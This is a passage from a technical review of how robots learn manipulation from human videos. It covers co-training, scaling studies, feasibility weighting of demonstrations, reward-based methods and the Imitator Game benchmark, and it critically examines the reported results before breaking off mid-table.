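Each training batch contains 16 human and 16 robot examples. The data for teaching one robot to put a cup on a saucer consisted of 10 hours of human recordings and 3.3 hours of robot demonstrations, so the even split gave an hour of robot data about three times the weight of an hour of human data. Because people move faster than robots, the program resamples one second of human movement and 1.5 seconds of robot movement to 100 steps each.

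This loss has no term for cups or saucers. It is lowest when the policy reproduces the recorded movements, so training yields a policy but no reward function. Every method in this section likewise copies behaviour without recovering an explicit objective.

The alternative to mixing is to train on human data first and then on robot data. *EasyMimic* compares the two approaches on a robot kit that costs under $300, with 100 human videos of each of four tasks. Mixing scored 0.88 out of 1, training in sequence scored 0.75, and training on 20 robot demonstrations alone scored 0.51. Each score averages only 40 attempts, so mixing's advantage over robot data alone is clearer than its advantage over training in sequence.

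*EgoVerse* repeats the comparison on three robots in different laboratories. Adding human data raised scores by up to 30%, but one robot got worse at loading a grocery bag. The group suspects that this robot's build forced its operators to use a different strategy from the one in the human videos.

The project also found that eight hours of people doing a task in many places helped little on their own, as did two hours recorded with the robot's own objects and scene. Two hours of each worked better than either alone, and performance rose further as the data from many places grew to eight hours.

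### When human data starts to help

Kareer and colleagues asked whether a robot could learn something that appears only in the human videos. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model made by the company Physical Intelligence, and collected three to five hours of human video per task. They trained the model on an equal mix of this video and robot data from the most similar task. It learned to predict the next movements and a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the spice bottle". They did not add a loss to align the two bodies.

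| Task | What only the human data covered | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table ("bussing") | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Pack eggs into two cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures for spice and the dresser are success rates, the bussing figure is the share of items placed correctly, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy. An accuracy of 57% is close to guessing, as expected from a policy that can pack eggs but was not trained to sort them. With human data, the policy placed four more eggs correctly on average. In another test, human data raised progress on sorting tools into a toolbox and latching it by 59 percentage points.

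Kareer and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause into reasoning failures, where the robot attempts the wrong subtask or chooses the wrong place, and dexterity failures, where it attempts the right thing but fumbles.

| Task | Reasoning failures, without and with human data | Dexterity failures, without and with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Spice | 39%, 6% | 29%, 23% |
| Dresser | 62%, 23% | 12%, 26% |
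| Bussing | 39%, 13% | 61%, 65% |
| Eggs | 52%, 50% | 43%, 15% |

On three of the tasks, the robot mainly learned what to do rather than how to move. Dexterity failures rose on two of them, perhaps because a robot that avoids an early mistake gets further and has more chances to drop something. On the egg task, by contrast, the main improvement was in placing the eggs carefully.

Still, the human data helped the robot learn how to move as well as which steps to follow. On the spice and dresser tasks, using human data to train both the subtask predictor and the movement predictor worked better than using it for only one of them. When only the movement predictor had human data, the subtask predictor kept repeating "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had picked it up.

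#### Six levels of pretraining

The main experiment repeats the four tests from six starting points:

- a vision-language model with no robot pretraining (0%)
- models pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task in the group's data for the robots being tested
- the 100% model with data from many other robots added.

The group trained two policies from each starting point, one with human data and one without, and measured transfer as the difference between them. Human data did not help at 0% or 25%. At 50%, it still did not help on the dresser task and may have done harm. The gains became substantial at 75% and 100%, and adding the other robots' data increased them.

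More pretraining appears to increase the benefit of human data, beyond any general improvement in the policy. On the egg task, the score without human data soon levelled off as pretraining grew, while the score with human data kept rising. On the spice task, increasing pretraining from 50% to 75% slightly improved the policy trained without human data and greatly improved the one trained with it.

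Kareer and colleagues call transfer "emergent" because it appears once the diversity of the pretraining data passes a critical threshold. Their evidence for this threshold is weaker than their evidence that transfer improves with diversity. Each result comes from 20 to 40 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, and a steady improvement could easily look like a jump. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the data's diversity from that of its amount.

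#### Compared with data from robots

On the egg and dresser tasks, human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For bussing, the paper reports 65% with target-robot data and 25% with "human data alone", although the 25% is hard to reconcile with the 63% in its main test. The group also collected 400 bussing demonstrations on a different robot arm, a UR5, which helped about as much on this task as the human data did. Both improved on the baseline, but neither matched data from the target robot.

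### What overlapping features can show

Kareer and colleagues compared the model's internal features for human and robot images to find out why pretraining mattered. They averaged 200 of the model's output vectors for each observation and used t-SNE to plot the averages in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. As pretraining became more diverse, the groups overlapped more and transfer improved.

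They argue that diverse pretraining produces features that don't depend on the body, and that these features make transfer possible. The plots fit this explanation, but they would look the same if pretraining improved transfer in some other way and the overlap were a side effect. For example, a model trained on many kitchens may work better in any new one, and its features may also depend less on what is holding the spice bottle.

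As with adversarial training, overlap doesn't show that the right moments match, since a hand filling the left carton could be paired with a gripper filling the right one. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, so the size of a gap between groups means little.

Testing whether overlap is the cause would require changing it while keeping the pretraining fixed. EgoBridge did something close to this by adding an alignment loss, which improved on plain co-training. That result supports a causal role for alignment, though in a much smaller model. In Lei and colleagues' experiments with simulated and real data, however, aligning the features helped only when the policy could still tell the domains apart.

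### Twenty thousand hours of human video

Kareer and colleagues needed a large collection of robot data before a few hours of human video became useful. Zheng and colleagues started with human video instead, training a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of it, covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. They then fine-tuned the model for a two-armed robot with 22-joint hands. The five test tasks included separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Most had 100 robot demonstrations each.

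They repeated this with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and about 20,000 hours of human video. The average score for task completion rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most, and showed no sign of levelling off. The models' error in predicting hand movements in unfamiliar human videos fell in step, following

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D.$$

Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by about 0.002. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. Measuring $D$ in thousands of hours would make more sense, with the error falling from 0.024 to 0.015. The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.998$), though it is based on only five points. A laboratory could use such a fit to estimate from human video alone whether more data would help, before running any robot.

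#### A small amount of matched data

Zheng and colleagues can add a stage called mid-training between training on human video and the final fine-tuning. They recorded about 30 human and five robot demonstrations for each of 344 tabletop tasks, a total of 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data. People wore cameras placed like the robot's, along with the gloves and trackers that operators use to control it. The human and robot demonstrations share tasks and viewpoints but don't need to be matched frame by frame.

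This stage mattered most when robot data was scarce. With a single robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, the model scored 0.88. On unscrewing water bottles, it scored 0.55 with one robot demonstration per bottle. Models that had skipped either the large-scale human video or the mid-training failed. However, mid-training had included folding towels, according to the project's web page, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), so folding a shirt was not an entirely new skill.

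Human pretraining also helped a robot with a quite different body, the Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. The pretraining raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested, provided that mid-training included some G1 data.

### An hour of human data against an hour of robot data

None of this shows whether human video is better than the same amount of robot data. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *HumanScale*. They trained the same model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, fine-tuned both versions on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, and measured the error in predicting a robot's actions. *Open-HumanWAM*, from an overlapping group, extends the comparison to success at simulated tasks.

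| Measure after 5,000 hours of pretraining | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale*: error on the 15 fine-tuning tasks | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| *HumanScale*: error on 25 other tasks | 0.0204 | 0.0254 |
| *Open-HumanWAM*: success with new backgrounds | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| *Open-HumanWAM*: success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights | 27.6% | 22.4% |

Pretraining on human data lowered the error on new tasks by about 20%. More human video kept reducing that error, but more robot data hardly did.

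The *HumanScale* abstract makes the advantage look much larger. It reports a 24% lower error and real-robot success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher. These figures compare human pretraining with no pretraining on human or robot data, although the sentence reporting them appears to compare human with robot data. On the real robot, the model with human pretraining succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, against 40% and 0% for the model without it. Those trials didn't include a robot-pretrained model.

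Matching the data by hours also favours human data, because people work faster. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours contained about 45,000 human recordings but 8,000 robot ones. Comparing by hours is a fair way to decide how to divide collection time, but it doesn't show that a human demonstration is more useful than a robot one. With only 100 hours of each, robot data gave slightly better results in both of the harder simulated settings.

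Every model in the table still needed robot demonstrations after training on human video, so the video didn't replace robot data in these experiments. *Open-HumanWAM* combined the two, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, and success on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5% without any fine-tuning for those tasks.

### Thirty minutes of video and no robot data

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on human demonstrations, without robot data or large-scale pretraining on human video. For each of four tasks, one person wore camera glasses and recorded about 30 minutes of demonstrations. A separate policy for each task then ran on a two-armed robot. The average success rate was 92.5%, with 40 attempts per task. The tasks were putting a croissant on a plate, restacking three cups, watering flowers with a spray head and a tap, and turning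 a crank three times.

The method edits the images in much the same way as Phantom, but its main addition is a direct description of where the hands and objects are. For each hand and object, the program computes a token of 29 numbers:

$$[\;\text{type},\;\; \text{pose from the camera},\;\; \text{left hand from here},\;\; \text{right hand from here},\;\; \text{grasp}\;].$$

The type and the grasp take one number each, and each pose takes nine. A pose "from here" is measured from the object, so a hand 20 cm above the croissant has the same numbers in its token wherever the table stands, and a gripper in the same position produces those numbers too. On the robot, the gripper takes the place of the hand.

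An experiment on the flower-watering task shows how much this matters.

| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Unedited human images | 7.5% |
| Edited images | 20% |
| Images of the robot itself | 32.5% |
| Unedited human images and tokens | 85% |
| Edited images and tokens | 95% |

Even perfectly matched images weren't enough for a policy trained on so little data. With the tokens, it no longer had to infer from pixels how far the nozzle was from the flowers.

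The group reports that 15 minutes of human video gave better results (75%) than 30 minutes of steering the robot (51.2%). The robot data trained a different method, ACT, without the tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human data. The evidence that the policy doesn't depend on one robot is stronger, because on the croissant and cup tasks it also worked on two other makes of arm without retraining.

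The tokens have limitations. The program estimates an object's position while the object is still, then assumes that it moves rigidly with the hand after the grasp, so it can't track a pen rolling between the fingers. It also needs accurate hand tracking from the glasses, and its precision doesn't improve beyond about 1 cm. Like Phantom, it requires a task that two fingers can do in the same way.

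### Why these results can agree

The results of *HumanEgo* and Kareer and colleagues appear to conflict because the two studies tested different uses of human data. Kareer and colleagues found that human data was useless without extensive robot pretraining, but they were testing whether a general model could take a new concept from human video, such as sorting eggs by colour, and combine it with movements it had learned from robots. *HumanEgo* trains one policy for one task and tests it on that task, sometimes with a new background or object.

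They also supply the correspondence between human and robot differently. *HumanEgo* builds it in by treating the thumb and index finger as the gripper and representing positions relative to objects. Kareer and colleagues' model shares only an action format with the human data and has to learn from images that a hand and a gripper are doing the same thing. *HumanEgo*'s policy reached only 7.5% when it had to learn this from unedited images, which fits Kareer and colleagues' finding that a model without broad pretraining gains nothing from human video.

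*EgoScale* and *HumanScale* don't contradict that finding either. Their models learned from thousands of hours of varied human video, while Kareer and colleagues used a few hours per task. The necessary variety can perhaps come from human data as well as robot data, although these models still needed robot demonstrations to learn to control a particular body.

The most direct test would be to give *HumanEgo*'s tokens to Kareer and colleagues' model at the 0% level, but nobody in these studies tried it. If human data then helped with a task like clearing the table, the model had lacked a correspondence between hand and gripper. Egg sorting would be harder, because a token records where an egg is but not its colour, so the model would have to learn colour from the images.

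## Handling demonstrations the learner cannot execute

Converting a hand's movement into gripper commands gives every human recording an action label, but the robot may be unable to carry out the action. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replaying human demonstrations on a robot arm. About half failed because the arm could not reach the required positions or make the required movements. For example, some people had gripped a frying pan from the side, which the arm could not do.

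A demonstration is feasible if the learner's body can perform its motion. An infeasible demonstration can still be useful, because the learner may be able to reach the same subgoals, or at least the same result, in another way.

### What becomes impossible

| What the learner lacks | Example | Demonstrated motion | Subgoal | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | An arm that reaches 1.2 m has to pull in a cup from 1.6 m | Impossible | Hand on the cup: impossible | Possible with a hook |
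| Joints or fingers | A gripper has to move five pens that a hand scooped up together | Impossible | Holding all five: impossible | Possible in five trips |
| Force | An arm that lifts 3 kg has to shelve a 5 kg bag of potatoes | Impossible | Full bag in the air: impossible | Possible only if it may split the load |
| Speed | A slow arm has to turn a pancake that a person tossed | Impossible | Pancake in the air: impossible | Possible with a spatula |
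| Touch | A robot that cannot feel has to find a key in a full bag | Possible | Recognising the key by feel: impossible | Possible only if it may empty the bag and look |
| A way of making contact | A gripper cannot slide its fingers under a plate | Impossible | Plate off the table: impossible | Possible by pushing, if the plate only has to move sideways |

The last column depends on what counts as the task. If the task requires keeping the potatoes in one bag, the weak arm cannot do it. Similarly, under Kim and colleagues' alignability condition, a robot cannot imitate a task that requires a joint it lacks.

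### Scoring how feasible a demonstration is

A learner can discard infeasible demonstrations or give them less weight. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, calculate the weight as follows:

1. Record the learner moving at random in a simulator, and train an inverse dynamics model on the recordings.
2. Start the learner in the demonstration's first state. At each step, use the model to choose an action that should take the learner to the demonstration's next state.
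3. Calculate $F$, the average distance between the learner's states and the demonstration's.
4. Convert this distance into a score, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$w_f = 1 - \frac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}.$$

Both thresholds come from replaying the learner's own random movements in the same way. $d_{\min}$ is the smallest resulting distance, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance after adding a small disturbance at every step.

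Suppose a demonstrator's hand moves outwards to positions at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 m. A learner that can reach only 1.2 m matches the first three positions and then stops there. The gaps are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20 cm, so $F$ is 6 cm. With thresholds of 1 cm and 9 cm, the score is $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$. If the demonstration continued to 1.5 and 1.6 m, $F$ would rise to about 14 cm and the score would be zero.

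A demonstration that stays within reach can also score 0.375 if errors in the inverse dynamics model make the learner drift by an average of 6 cm. These errors compound because each wrong action leaves the learner slightly out of position for the next one. The thresholds allow for some drift, but a poor model will still make feasible demonstrations look infeasible.

Cao and Sadigh mixed three kinds of demonstration in their experiments. In the tests below, 1% were optimal and came from the learner's own body, 49.5% were poor attempts by that body, and 49.5% were optimal for a different body. The table gives the average total reward of the learned policies.

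| Learner | No weighting | Feasibility alone | Optimality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer with a locked back joint | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer with a locked front joint | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near the x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Four-legged robot, legs near the y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Real arm with three working joints | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

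Checking feasibility alone usually helped little, because the learner can also execute poor demonstrations made with its own body. The optimality score removes these by comparing each demonstration's total reward with the highest total from a similar starting point. However, someone has to supply the totals, because an ordinary video of a person doesn't include them.

#### Learning the score through practice

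Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replace the inverse dynamics model with reinforcement learning. The learner practises following the demonstrations as closely as it can. If $d_t$ is the remaining gap at step $t$, the score is

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - R_{\max}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad R = -\sum_t \gamma^t d_t,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best result for any demonstration, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls. The practice needed about 500,000 simulated steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation learning that followed.

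The table compares the scores on four simulated robots. Most of the demonstrations came from bodies very unlike the learner's.

| Robot | What differed between bodies | No feasibility score | Inverse dynamics score | Score learned through practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Joint limits | 31 | 48 | 74 |
| Two-legged walker | Foot friction | 261 | 227 | 3,144 |
| Half-cheetah | Joint force | 2,444 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
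| Hopper | Gravity | 3,010 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

On the hopper, using the inverse dynamics score gave much worse results than using no score, which fits the concern about model error. The practice-based score had the highest average on every robot, but its lead over the inverse dynamics score was not statistically significant for the swimmer or the half-cheetah. The lead was clearly significant on a real arm with three working joints, which had to put a book on a shelf. In that test, 43 of the 48 demonstrations came from a seven-joint arm that could move around the books already there, while the three-joint arm had to go over them.

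The discount $\gamma = 0.9$ keeps one early mistake from dominating the score through the later errors it causes. But it also means that problems near the end of a long demonstration barely affect the score. A constant gap that opens at step 50 counts less than 1% as much as one that opens at the first step, so a long demonstration that becomes impossible for the learner near the end could keep almost its full weight.

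Neither score detects demonstrations that are feasible but unsuitable. If a wheeled robot takes a detour up a ramp, a legged robot can easily follow, so the demonstration gets the highest score. The learner may still mistake the wheeled robot's limits for a preference. Cao, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle demonstrators more restricted than the learner.

#### Updating the score as the robot improves

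Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, score individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct the robot's own movements. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated step poorly, the robot has probably never done anything like it, so that step gets a low weight. The network keeps learning as the robot practises, so a step's weight can rise when the robot learns new movements.

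In one test, a simulated point had to travel 8 m. It learned from ten demonstrations within its speed limit and ten that were too fast, and succeeded in 90% of attempts with the weights and 15% without them. In a second test, the demonstrations took five routes, only two of them feasible, and the success rate was 100% with the weights and 50% without them. A weighting method designed for poor-quality demonstrations had a 20% success rate in both tests.

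These weights measure what the robot has done rather than what it can do, so a feasible movement far from anything it tries may never gain weight. The cut-offs also depend on how the demonstrations' errors compare with one another, and these cut-offs gradually loosen during training, so the designer still has to choose how much to admit.

#### Asking for a better demonstration

When the demonstrator is available, the system can prompt another attempt. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) had people demonstrate with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper. Its handle vibrates when the demonstrator exceeds the robot's speed or position limits, and a colour-coded display afterwards shows which parts of the movement the robot could follow. Across two tasks and 15 participants, their full method improved imitation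 performance more than 3.2-fold over learning without this feedback.

Takahashi and colleagues' feasibility score averages six components, three for position and three for orientation, so a movement that is impossible in one component but perfect in the other five can score 0.83. They also use an inverse dynamics model to supply the missing robot actions, and warn that its errors can seriously harm the policy.

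### Keeping only the coarse part of a movement

A demonstration with a sideways grasp that the robot can't perform still shows where the pan is and where it should go. X-Diffusion is designed to keep this information and ignore the grasp. It uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action step by step. During training, the program adds known amounts of noise to recorded actions, and the policy learns to remove it.

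Suppose a human hand and a gripper approach the same pan along paths 4 cm apart. With noise of standard deviation 1 cm added to one measured position, an ideal classifier could tell the hand from the gripper about 98% of the time. With 8 cm of noise, it could do so only about 60% of the time, which is close to guessing, but it could still distinguish the pan from a target 40 cm away more than 99% of the time. At that noise level, the robot can learn which way to move from the human recording without learning how to grip.

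Pace and colleagues train a classifier $c$ to estimate the probability that a noisy action $A^k$, in state $s$, came from the robot. For each human action, they then find the lowest noise level $k$ at which this probability reaches one half:

$$k^* = \min\{k : c(k, A^k, s) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The policy trains on the human action only at noise level $k^*$ and above, but on robot actions at every level. When the policy runs, it removes the heaviest noise first, so human data can influence the general direction of a movement, while the final details come from robot data and from human actions that closely resemble robot actions.

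The group collected five robot and 100 human demonstrations for each of five tasks, including sliding a plate between a fork and knife and hanging a mug on a rack. They tested each method ten times per task. X-Diffusion's average success rate was 16% higher than the alternatives'. If this means percentage points, that is eight more successes in 50 attempts.

Mixing in all the human data without this rule brought little or no improvement over training on the five robot demonstrations alone, and one such method did worse. The robot tried to copy sideways grasps that it could not perform. Manually removing the human demonstrations that had failed on replay helped, but X-Diffusion kept those demonstrations and did better on every task.

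That result suggests that infeasible demonstrations contain useful information, but it may also reflect how X-Diffusion treats the feasible ones. Nearly all of the feasible human demonstrations differed somewhat from the robot's way of moving. X-Diffusion limits their influence, whereas the filtered policy used them at every noise level. Applying the noise rule to the feasible half alone would show how much the infeasible half adds.

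The classifier also measures how closely a movement resembles the robot's recordings, not whether the robot can perform it. With only five recordings per task, it could easily classify a feasible but unfamiliar movement as human and exclude its details.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies the same principle to imperfect robot data. One test combined smooth, short paths from one motion planner with jittery paths from another. Training on the smooth paths alone produced smooth movement but poor success. Adding the jittery paths raised success to at least 99%, both with ordinary mixing and when they were used only at high noise levels, but the policy that used them only at high noise levels moved twice as smoothly. The flaw in this test was local jitter, which noise hides well. An unreachable cup is a larger-scale problem, because even the coarse part of that demonstration would send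 the robot towards a place it can't reach.

### Keeping the subtasks and using the robot's own movements

A person may move a kettle with one hand while switching on a light with the other. A one-armed robot can do both, but only one after the other. Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, address this with RHyME, which takes every action from robot recordings:

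1. Cut each robot recording into short clips.
2. For each clip, find the most similar clip in a collection of human videos.
3. Join the human clips into an imagined demonstration of the robot's task.
4. Train the policy to produce the robot's recorded actions from either the robot's video or the imagined human one.

The program compares clips using optimal transport, which ignores the order of frames. That is a weakness in a reward, but here it helps match a human doing two actions at once with a robot doing them one after the other. A version based on temporal cycle-consistency did worse. It could match the robot's kettle frame to a human frame showing both actions, then match that human frame back to the robot's light-switch frame.

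In the hardest simulated test, the demonstrator performed two tasks at once. The robot completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks with RHyME and 1% with XSkill, which matches short clips through shared prototypes. On a real arm trained with 40 robot recordings and about 15 minutes of human video, RHyME completed 67% of the tasks shown in ten videos of new task combinations, and XSkill completed 33%.

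The robot recordings have to contain every task and the transitions between tasks. If no recording shows the arm moving from the kettle to the light, RHyME may not learn how to connect the two. It can therefore recombine skills the robot already has, but it doesn't discover new ones, such as a new way to lift a plate.

### Keeping the object's motion and finding a new movement

Reinforcement learning can discover one. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, start with a single video from a depth camera. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, tracks the object and rewards a simulated robot for moving it along the same path. With $T_t$ for the object's position and orientation at step $t$, and $T^*_t$ for its target in the video, the reward is

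$$r_t = \exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert T^*_t k_i - T_t k_i\rVert\Big).$$

The $k_i$ are three points at a distance $L$ from the object's centre, one along each axis, and $\alpha$ is a weight. If $L$ is 10 cm, a quarter turn about one axis moves two of the points by 14 cm each, giving a total error of 28 cm, the same as shifting the object about 9 cm without turning it. A larger $L$ makes orientation matter more.

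The person's hand provides only a starting pose, taken just before the object moves. From there, the robot finds its own movements. In the hardest task, it had to tilt a plate up against a wall, lift it and put it in a dish rack. The person lifted the plate with the ring and little fingers before changing grip. The robot's much larger, four-fingered hand tilted the plate with its ring finger and clamped it between two other fingers.

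Across seven real tasks, with ten attempts at each, Human2Sim2Robot beat replaying the person's hand movements by 55%, even when the replay allowed for the object's new position. It beat behaviour cloning from the same video by 68%. Adding a reward for following the person's fingertips slowed learning in simulation and brought no substantial improvement.

The object's path mattered much more. When the reward specified only the final position in the rack, or a straight path towards it, the simulated robot kept trying to lift the plate directly and got stuck. The plate was too large to grasp while it lay flat, and tilting it against the wall first kept the reward low for a long time.

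*X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia et al., 2025) also rewards the robot for reproducing the object's motion, but moves on to the next target only when the object reaches the current one, so a slow robot doesn't fall behind the video. After reinforcement learning in simulation, it renders 500 successful attempts under different lighting and camera angles, and trains a second policy to work from images alone.

On five real tasks, X-Sim improved average task progress by 30% over the alternatives. Replaying the person's hand path relative to the object worked well when the person's motion happened to suit the robot, but failed when the arm could not follow it. In a separate test of placing a mustard bottle, one minute of human video gave 90% success, compared with 70% for ten minutes of steering the robot. The one minute doesn't include the time spent scanning the scene and objects or training in simulation.

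X-Sim also reached 83.3% progress on a letter-arranging task, compared with 43.3% for Human2Sim2Robot. The gap is mostly due to how the two policies sense the object. X-Sim's policy uses camera images, while Human2Sim2Robot's relies on a continuous estimate of the object's position, and even small errors in that estimate can make it fail.

Lum and colleagues trace most of their failures to inaccurate estimates of the object's pose when something hid it, or to policies that exploited unrealistic friction in the simulator. The thin plate also slipped easily from the large hand. The policy received no touch readings, so it had to handle the plate using only the plate's estimated pose and the robot's joint positions and speeds.

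Both systems use an explicit reward for matching the object's motion in one video to produce a policy for that task. The reward still works only if the robot can move the object as the person did, which rules out demonstrations like the one where the person scoops up five pens together. Rewarding only the full cup would let the robot move the pens in separate trips, but the plate experiment shows how hard it can be to learn from the final result alone.

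### Limits of the body and limits of the method

A fixed arm with a 1.2 m reach cannot touch a cup 1.6 m away without a tool, however it is trained. Software also cannot add a joint that the task requires or let the motors lift a load beyond their limit. In these cases, someone has to change the robot, give it a tool or accept a different result. A robot without touch sensing has a similar problem if the task depends on something its other sensors cannot detect, but adding a sensor may solve it.

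Other failures come from limitations of the current methods. Dan and colleagues' method requires a 3D scan of each object, handles only rigid objects, and uses the simulator's default mass and friction. Lum and colleagues' system tracks only one object at a time and hasn't been tested on a two-fingered gripper. More robot recordings could supply the transitions that RHyME lacks, and a better dynamics model would make feasibility scores more accurate.

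It can be hard to tell which kind of limit a robot has reached. The practice-based score gives the best available demonstration a weight of 1 even if the robot can't execute any of the demonstrations. Failure after long training doesn't prove that a task is impossible either, since the simulated hand that got stuck on the flat plate could rack it when given a better reward. An engineer can often calculate before training whether the robot has enough reach and lifting force. For a new way of making contact, a longer search may be the best test available.

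## Testing whether the task was learned

Suppose a robot watches a video of a person dropping a pen into a cup and then does the same. If the cup is where it was in the video, the robot could have succeeded by repeating the hand's path, without using the cup's position. To find out whether the robot was pursuing the goal, a tester has to change the scene so that repeating the path would no longer put the pen in the cup.

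| Change to the scene | Robot that repeats the motion | Robot that pursues the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pen in the cup | Pen in the cup |
| The cup is 20 cm further left | Pen on the bare table | Pen in the cup |
| The cup has moved, and a plate is in its old place | Pen on the plate | Pen in the cup |
| The cup is gone, and a jar is somewhere else | Pen on the bare table | Pen in the jar |

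Recording where each pen lands, as well as whether the attempt succeeded, helps explain failures. Pens that land around the cup's old position suggest copying, while pens scattered around its new position suggest poor aim. The unchanged scene is still worth testing, because a robot that fails there may simply be unable to hold a pen.

### The Imitator Game

*The Imitator Game*, a benchmark from August 2026, applies this idea at four levels. The demonstration stays the same, but the robot's scene differs more from it at each level. In one example, a person makes tea by steeping a tea bag.

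| Level | What differs in the robot's scene | Tea example | What the robot should reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The tea bag is on the right, as in the video | The movement |
| L1 | The layout | The tea bag is in front | The final state of the objects |
| L2 | An object's appearance or shape | There are loose tea leaves instead | The task |
| L3 | An object's function | There is only matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose |

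In The Imitator Game benchmark, mimicry is enough at L0, but L1 already requires emulation. The benchmark has about 20,000 paired episodes, including 11,700 on a real two-armed robot and 10,000 in simulation. They cover more than 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and hospitals. The recordings are public as the *IG-10K Dataset*.

The group tested nine models in 15 versions. Four were vision-language-action models, which received a detailed written description of the video. XSkill and UniSkill turned the video into skills, and three smaller policies received an embedding of it. In simulation, each version attempted five tasks from its training data and five new ones at every level, with ten attempts per combination. Four of the nine models also made five attempts per combination on the real robot.

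In simulation, a program checked the final state. For pouring, it checked that the cup held enough liquid and little had spilled. On the real robot, ten volunteers did all the scoring. They watched the demonstration beside two attempts, judged whether each had succeeded, rated the imitation from 0 to 10 and picked the better one. They didn't know which model made each attempt or the level. Volunteers also scored the simulated attempts, and the success rates from their judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the program's. Only one volunteer judged each comparison, and the paper doesn't report how well the volunteers agreed.

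The table shows average success rates. The new tasks appear both before and after the models received ten paired demonstrations of each.

| Test | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, trained tasks | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Real robot, new tasks, no demonstrations | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Real robot, new tasks, ten demonstrations | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Simulation, trained tasks | 62% | 57% | 48% | 63% |
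| Simulation, new tasks, ten demonstrations | 58% | 55% | 37% | 54% |

The paper concludes that performance collapses when the robot must use an object with a different function. This is true of two of the three real-robot rows. In simulation, performance is lowest at L2, where the designers also switched which arm had to act. At L3, the robot could often handle the simulated substitutes much like the original objects.

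Even on the real robot, the drop is hard to interpret as a failure to infer the purpose. The training data covered all four levels equally, so the robot had already practised the trained tasks with the substitute objects. Only new tasks without demonstrations required it to work out a substitution for itself, and on those tasks L3 was no harder than L0. Many failures also had nothing to do with understanding, such as when the gripper closed before reaching the object or let go too early.

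On new tasks without demonstrations, success was low at every level. According to the abstract, every model scored below 13%, but this applies only to simulation, where the best version reached 13%. XSkill reached 29% on the real robot.

Ten paired demonstrations of each new task raised average success from 6% to 51% in simulation and from 20% to 38% on the real robot. Models trained on those ten demonstrations alone, without the benchmark's other data, reached 35% in simulation and 25% on the real robot, so the earlier training on that data added 16 and 13 points. Increasing the number of earlier training tasks from 15 to 45 raised real-robot success after the ten demonstrations from 31% to about 45%. But the earlier training used robot recordings as well as human videos, so these figures don't show how much the human videos contributed. Training another set of models on the robot recordings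 alone would help to separate the two contributions.

A policy might also ignore the video and identify the task from the objects on the table. To check this, the group kept the simulated scene the same but showed the policies a video of an unrelated task. Success on trained tasks fell from 67% to 0% for one policy, but only from 81% to 30% for another, which could evidently identify some tasks from the scene alone. Even a fall to zero shows only that the policy needs the right video. The policy may still be using the video as a label for a memorised task, so new tasks are a better test.

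The four levels vary the scene but keep the difference between human and robot bodies roughly fixed. A robot's score at L3 therefore doesn't show how well it would do with a less human-like gripper. RHyME's tests instead varied the mismatch between bodies in a similar scene. Running all four levels on several robots with different bodies would show whether a new body makes substitution harder.

### Comparisons that support a claim of transfer

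Suppose a robot trained on 50 robot demonstrations and 200 human videos succeeds 60% of the time. To tell whether the human videos helped, we need to compare that rate with the success rate of a robot trained on only the 50 robot demonstrations.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The same 50 robot demonstrations without the videos | Whether the videos added anything |
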